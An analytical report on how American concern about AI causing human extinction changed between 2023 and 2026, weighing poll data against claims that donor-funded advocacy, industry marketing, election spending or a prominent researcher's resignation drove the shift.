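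Experiments may also underestimate the effects of media because they are so short. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reviewed ten years of *PNAS* experiments that showed people some material and then asked for their opinions or decisions, and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. The average viewer of AI in Context's first documentary watched for about six times as long, and subscribers to a channel such as Species may watch for years. The researchers acknowledge that experiments like theirs cannot detect what happens over months of viewing. Repetition could build up small effects, or viewers could get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

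People can change their minds about AI risk without changing what they do. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment with 993 respondents. Parents who read that unrestricted AI tools could erode children's skills became much more pessimistic about the long-term effect on quantitative reasoning. They were still willing to pay as much for the tools as other parents, but they became more supportive of restrictions on everyone. A parent may reasonably fear that a child who gives up AI alone will fall behind classmates who keep using it.

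## Why did public concern rise, and did paid advocacy cause it?

Americans were no more worried about AI ending humanity in April 2026 than they had been in April 2023. In between, concern fell by ten points and then recovered, mostly before the largest known paid campaigns. Since 2023 liberals have become much more worried, while conservatives have hardly changed. Sponsored videos reached too few people to explain much of this, though donors may have had more influence through the researchers, reporters and politicians they helped.

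### What the repeated polls show

Long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare (Our World in Data), because pollsters keep changing the question. YouGov is an exception. It first asked how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race" on 3 April 2023, and has asked since. In that first poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov 2023).

Some people suspected that an earlier question in that survey, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", had frightened respondents, so YouGov ran a second survey a few days later. This time it asked that question last, listed eight other possible causes of extinction and let people call extinction by AI impossible. The result was again 46%.

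Concern then fell to 43% in November, when YouGov (2023) repeated the question, and to 39% the following March (YouGov, 2024). By late 2024 it was 36%. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (Nanji) traces that figure to a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults, and it is consistent with the results before and after it. Concern then rose again (YouGov, 2025), reaching 45% in YouGov (2026).

| Date of YouGov survey | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect AI's effects on society to be negative |
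|---|---|---|
| April 2023 (both surveys) | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| March 2024 | 39% | 42% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| March to April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

Most of these surveys had just over 1,000 respondents, so a gap of less than about five or six points between two of them could be due to chance. The fall to 36% and the rise to 45% are both larger than that, but the two-point difference between June 2025 and April 2026 is within that range.

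Concern about extinction rose roughly as much as general pessimism about AI. Between late 2024 and spring 2026, the share of people who expected AI to be bad for society rose by 12 points, and concern about extinction rose by nine. If warnings of extinction had driven the change, concern about extinction would probably have risen more than general pessimism. The comparison isn't conclusive, because anyone who came to fear extinction would also expect AI to be bad for society.

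A bigger change came earlier, on a broader question. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. According to the questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026), the jump happened between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023, when most people first heard of ChatGPT.

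The call for a pause and the statement on extinction also came in those months. Both were advocacy by donor-supported groups, but newspapers reported them without payment. The Future of Life Institute didn't launch its programme for paying video makers until 2025. The largest increase in concern came before then, and concern about extinction fell during 2024 while donors went on spending. Both facts are hard to explain if money created the public's unease.

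Most of the recovery in 2025 also came before the publicity that might explain it. Seven of its nine points had arrived by the end of June. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out that September, and the institute announced its $8 million advertising campaign the following February.

### Liberals and conservatives

The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, their rise alone would add nearly five points to the national figure. But the national figure was no higher in April 2026 than three years before, so either much of the liberals' rise came after April, or some other group had become less worried by then.

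Other polls suggest that the partisan gap is recent. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI, although a survey of 403 people could easily miss a modest one. Early in 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. In a YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The questions differ, so these figures don't measure precisely how much the gap has widened.

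Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Republicans who said they were more concerned than excited fell by nine points while the share of Democrats rose, leaving both at about 50%.

Party cues are a good explanation for this. People who know little about a subject often adopt the views of politicians they trust, and since 2025 a Republican administration has championed the AI industry. In September 2026 Trump was dismissing fears of an AI takeover while Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence. A Republican who had felt uneasy about AI in 2023 now had a reason to associate that unease with the other side.

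Paid advocacy could produce a similar split if liberals watch more of the sponsored channels, or if conservatives see the same messages and reject them. Engagious's focus groups showed some of this rejection, since warnings from AI executives did not persuade conservatives. But the decline in concern among Republicans needs another explanation, because sponsors pay for warnings about AI to raise concern.

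### A resignation seen 110 million times

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". "There will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything," he wrote on X. By the next afternoon Lost Coast Outpost, which covers Humboldt County in rural northern California, had quoted him in a reader poll titled *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026).

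Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. It became much bigger news when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him. The team studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

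Others in the industry also voiced concern. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that without better methods he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence. Axios explains that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. The public heard it the way they would hear a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

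A week after Coxon's post, NPR's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who was scrolling through posts by AI insiders as she walked home from dropping her children off at school, and stopped abruptly.

Earlier that year, few voters in The Argument's June poll ranked AI among their top issues. When The Argument discussed the results, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change that. In polls after Coxon's post, two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll were concerned about human survival. Most people still did not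 want to halt AI, and CBS News found that Americans preferred to slow its development.

The gap between The Argument's result in June and Quinnipiac's in September doesn't measure the effect of the resignation, because one poll asked whether extinction was likely and the other asked about concern. But in late September, YouGov did describe American concerns as "rising quickly". American election advertising can't explain a similar trend in Britain, which YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes in a week of warnings about AI.

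The warnings therefore probably raised concern in September, though people also give more anxious answers in weeks when a danger dominates the news. The timing doesn't show how long the effect lasted, but it does rule out the episode as a cause of the jump in 2023 or the recovery in 2025.

The episode is also hard to describe as paid advocacy. Coxon gave up a job to issue his warning, and Hubinger's statement embarrassed his employer at least as much as it helped. Industry groups amplified the backlash that followed, but the alarm began with the two researchers' own accounts.

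### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, thinks donors manufactured the public's distrust. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed it on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He said a few billionaires close to effective altruism had used "propaganda money" to buy a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI.

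Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture. She had by then traced more than $1 billion to donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and concluded that their movement was "top down" rather than grassroots. In her newer map, from October 2026, the total is $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz's foundation.

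The argument that paid advocacy raised public concern is most convincing when it doesn't assume that anyone is lying. In this version, one foundation pays for most of a field. Its grants support researchers who look for dangers, nonprofits that publicise the findings, fellowships for reporters who write about them and cartoons that explain them. The public hears the same warning from many people who seem independent, and reasonably concludes that there is some truth to it. This is a fair description of part of Coefficient Giving's work, since it has supported Rational Animations and the Tarbell fellowships.

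Most of the money, however, paid for other things. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI collects data on AI and tests models. Its findings sometimes reach the news, but its purpose is research.

The known spending on public communication is a small fraction of Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion total. The full $8 million budget of the Future of Life Institute's Protect What's Human campaign, a year of the institute's grants to video makers, all of Rational Animations' grants and ten years of costs for Robert Miles's channel add up to about $14.6 million, or 0.5% of that total. This leaves out ControlAI's fees to creators, MIRI's work on its book and the salaries of press officers. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, about 95% of the money would have gone to other things.

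Some larger totals also include money that nobody has spent. In a report publicised by the New York Post, the Bull Moose Project puts the donors' spending at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion "publicly pledged". *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post about the Post's article, calls it "deceptive even for them". Money pledged for the future cannot have changed anyone's opinion in 2025. Of the $5.9 billion, the Bull Moose Project counts only $611 million, about a tenth, as going to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving also funds work unrelated to AI, such as global health, which may account for much of the rest.

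Sacks also pointed out that 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The gap is real, but the two countries differ in so many ways that we can't infer from it what effect donors had. Countries with similar politics and less American campaigning would be a better comparison. In Seismic's survey, about 60% of people across the United States and four European countries were concerned about losing control of AI, so even if every American surveyed had been concerned, the European average would have been about 50%.

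Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI were not those the billionaires discuss. The polls mostly support his claim. In April 2026, 63% of Americans told YouGov they were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, compared with 18% about the end of the human race. But 57% were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions, which is much closer to the safety groups' warnings.

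Open Philanthropy, as the foundation was then called, replied that it wants both AI's benefits and protection from its risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of those risks. That may be true, but it doesn't address Weiss-Blatt's point about concentrated funding. People in a field that gets 71% of its money from one foundation have reason to be careful about disagreeing with that foundation.

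### The claim that fear is marketing

The technology critic Paris Marx makes almost the opposite accusation, that AI companies spread fear to sell their products. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, argues that firms use unproven warnings of extinction to justify regulatory restrictions on smaller rivals. Matthew Petti, writing in Reason, also finds it "weird" that the most dramatic warnings come from inside the companies, but he attributes them to "an almost religious belief" in superintelligence rather than salesmanship. He objects that sincere fear would leave the technology in the hands of a monopoly.

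Anthropic had an obvious reason to want attention in September 2026, because it was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible value of $2 trillion. Some people took Hubinger's post for deliberate "fear marketing", but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling what it hopes to build would be an odd way to sell shares.

In 2024 Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete, answered the claim that fear sells AI by collecting what the heads of the biggest technology companies say. Nearly all of them played down the fear, though they would have had reason to spread it if it sold AI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but said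 less and less about extinction as the company came closer to making a profit. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed a Californian bill with binding safety rules in 2024, which they would be unlikely to do if the warnings were meant to get such rules.

Lovely's evidence is strong against an industry-wide scheme but weaker against the suspicion that one company benefits from public fear of AI. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer and pays to support candidates who want binding rules, so it may well benefit even if its staff are sincere. Lovely himself thought that OpenAI had benefited most from the hype.

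Sacks and Marx can't both be right about who is behind the fear, but donors and companies aren't clearly separate. The technology site TNW points out that safety funding increasingly depends on the same few AI companies, whether it comes from founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets.

The companies' motives matter less than their credibility in explaining public opinion. People pay attention when someone who builds a product warns that it could kill them, and they would even if the warning were a sales pitch.

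### Election spending in 2026

By 6 November, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the midterm elections, according to Gage. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) had reported on the surge in spending three weeks before the vote. Groups that wanted tighter control of AI spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by groups on the industry's side, although the pro-industry Leading the Future still had over $20 million in reserve.

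Not all of the $44.4 million came from people who fear extinction. Part of it came from Public First, the network that Anthropic supports. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in July that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC. Some of the rest came from left-wing populist groups, whose backers include teachers' unions and employees of AI companies. These groups object to who controls AI and want to make the industry's donations embarrassing for any candidate who takes them.

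The populist groups opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost, and Leading the Future lost the three competitive general-election races it entered. These results are weak evidence of the advertising's effect, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day and most of the losing candidates were Republicans. The Democrats whom Public First backed won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost.

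In one election, the critics' super PACs spent about three times as much as all the communication projects in the $14.6 million sum. If paid messages against AI reached a mass audience in 2026, they probably did so more through campaign advertising than through YouTube. But the super PACs' spending could not have caused a rise in concern that was nearly complete by June 2025.

### How far could sponsored videos move opinion?

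The two videos that ControlAI is known to have sponsored, on Rational Animations and SciShow, drew 3.4 million views between them. There are about 267 million adults in the United States. Suppose that every view came from a different American adult, and that the videos persuaded 5% of these viewers to call themselves concerned about extinction when they had not been before. National concern would then rise by

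3.4 ÷ 267 × 5% ≈ 0.06 percentage points.

The first assumption is generous, because both channels have viewers around the world, some people watch a video twice, and many leave after a few minutes. The second is harder to judge. In experiments, headlines about extinction had a clear immediate effect on newcomers, so a good video might persuade more than 5% of them, at least for a while, but some viewers would have been concerned already.

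The calculation can assume more persuasion and include more videos. AI in Context's two most popular videos had about 13 million views, and Species' film about the Anthropic experiment had 10 million. Adding the two sponsored videos brings the total to 26.4 million.

| Videos included | Views, each from a different US adult | Share of viewers persuaded | Rise in national concern |
|---|---|---|---|
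| The two ControlAI sponsorships | 3.4 million | 5% | 0.06 points |
| The two ControlAI sponsorships | 3.4 million | 20% | 0.25 points |
| Those two and three of the biggest other hits | 26.4 million | 5% | 0.5 points |
| Those two and three of the biggest other hits | 26.4 million | 20% | 2 points |

Even the figure in the last row is well below the nine-point rise after late 2024, and most of that rise came before 80,000 Hours and Species could have reached these totals. Nine points is about 24 million American adults. If a campaign persuaded 5% of the adults it reached, it would have to reach 480 million different adults to persuade that many, and the US has only 267 million.

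Protect What's Human is the only known campaign whose budget might be large enough to measurably raise public concern. At Abramovitch's estimate of eight minutes of viewing per dollar, $8 million would buy 64 million minutes, or 128 million showings of a half-minute advertisement, about one for every two adults in the country. If each showing reached a different adult and 5% of them were persuaded, concern would rise by 2.4 percentage points. But few half-minute advertisements persuade 5% of viewers, and the campaign's first ones ran in only five states and showed almost no technology.

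Coxon's post had about 32 times as many views as the two sponsored videos. That ratio overstates the difference, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, and reading a few lines takes less time than watching a documentary. But television and newspapers then repeated Coxon's warning to people who never use X, while the sponsored videos got little coverage until reporters became interested in who had paid for them.

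### Indirect influence

If advocates mainly influence people who influence others, view counts are the wrong measure of their effect. A senator alarmed by a ControlAI briefing may hold a hearing, and news programmes that cover it would spread the warning further. No published study traces speeches or hearings back to these briefings, so this effect could be large or close to nothing. A researcher could start by comparing what lawmakers said about AI before and after they met ControlAI.

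Paid advocacy seems to have had less reach through journalism. Extinction or loss of control came up in just under 3% of the AI articles in the 27-country study, so fellowships for reporters can't have made either a common news topic in those years.

Donors may have had their greatest influence through AI researchers, since many of those whose training they funded went to work for AI companies. Some of the insiders who alarmed the public in September 2026 may owe their careers, or at least their way of thinking about the danger, to that money. This is the most plausible form of Sacks's claim, but funding researchers' education is very different from paying for propaganda, because donors can't decide what the researchers will conclude ten years later or when one of them will resign. Geoffrey Hinton, who became prominent in AI long before this money existed, also puts the chance of extinction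 at 10% to 20%.

### Jobs, data centres and faster progress

Fear for jobs is the most common alternative explanation, and it helps explain why Americans' views of AI have become more negative. The share who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). But this fear has not moved together with concern about extinction. The share of workers who told YouGov that AI would cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about extinction rose. When fear for jobs then rose steeply, concern about extinction barely changed.

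Few Americans have lost work to AI themselves. In April 2026, 74% told YouGov that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of it, and 13% weren't sure, which leaves about 13% who had been affected or knew someone who had. The share of workers who worry about their own jobs has stayed close to 35% since July 2023.

People have more direct experience of data centres, or at least of arguments about them. In July 2026 the governor of New York ordered a one-year halt to new data centres above a certain size, and voters across the country rejected them that November. Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. People who resent a higher electricity bill have no particular reason to expect human extinction, but they may be more willing to believe the worst about the companies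 responsible.

Other attitudes worsened as well. In a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. None of the campaigns about superintelligence were trying to change views on AI in education. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31%, with a sharper fall among young adults.

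Using AI might also make people more concerned about it, though the evidence is mixed. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. Age could account for much of that gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65 and probably used AI more. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly thought it would be good for society, and 27% thought it would be bad.

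Faster AI progress does not seem to explain the rise in concern, though AI safety groups would prefer that explanation because it would mean that the public is responding to the danger itself. AI improved enormously over these years, but people's expectations of it did not rise. In March 2024, 58% of Americans told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. Two years later the figure was 54%, and the share who thought AI was already more intelligent had fallen from 14% to 10%. Most people can't judge progress from a chatbot's answers to everyday questions. They are more likely to hear about it from the people who build AI, and in September 2026 a resignation got their attention rather than a new model.
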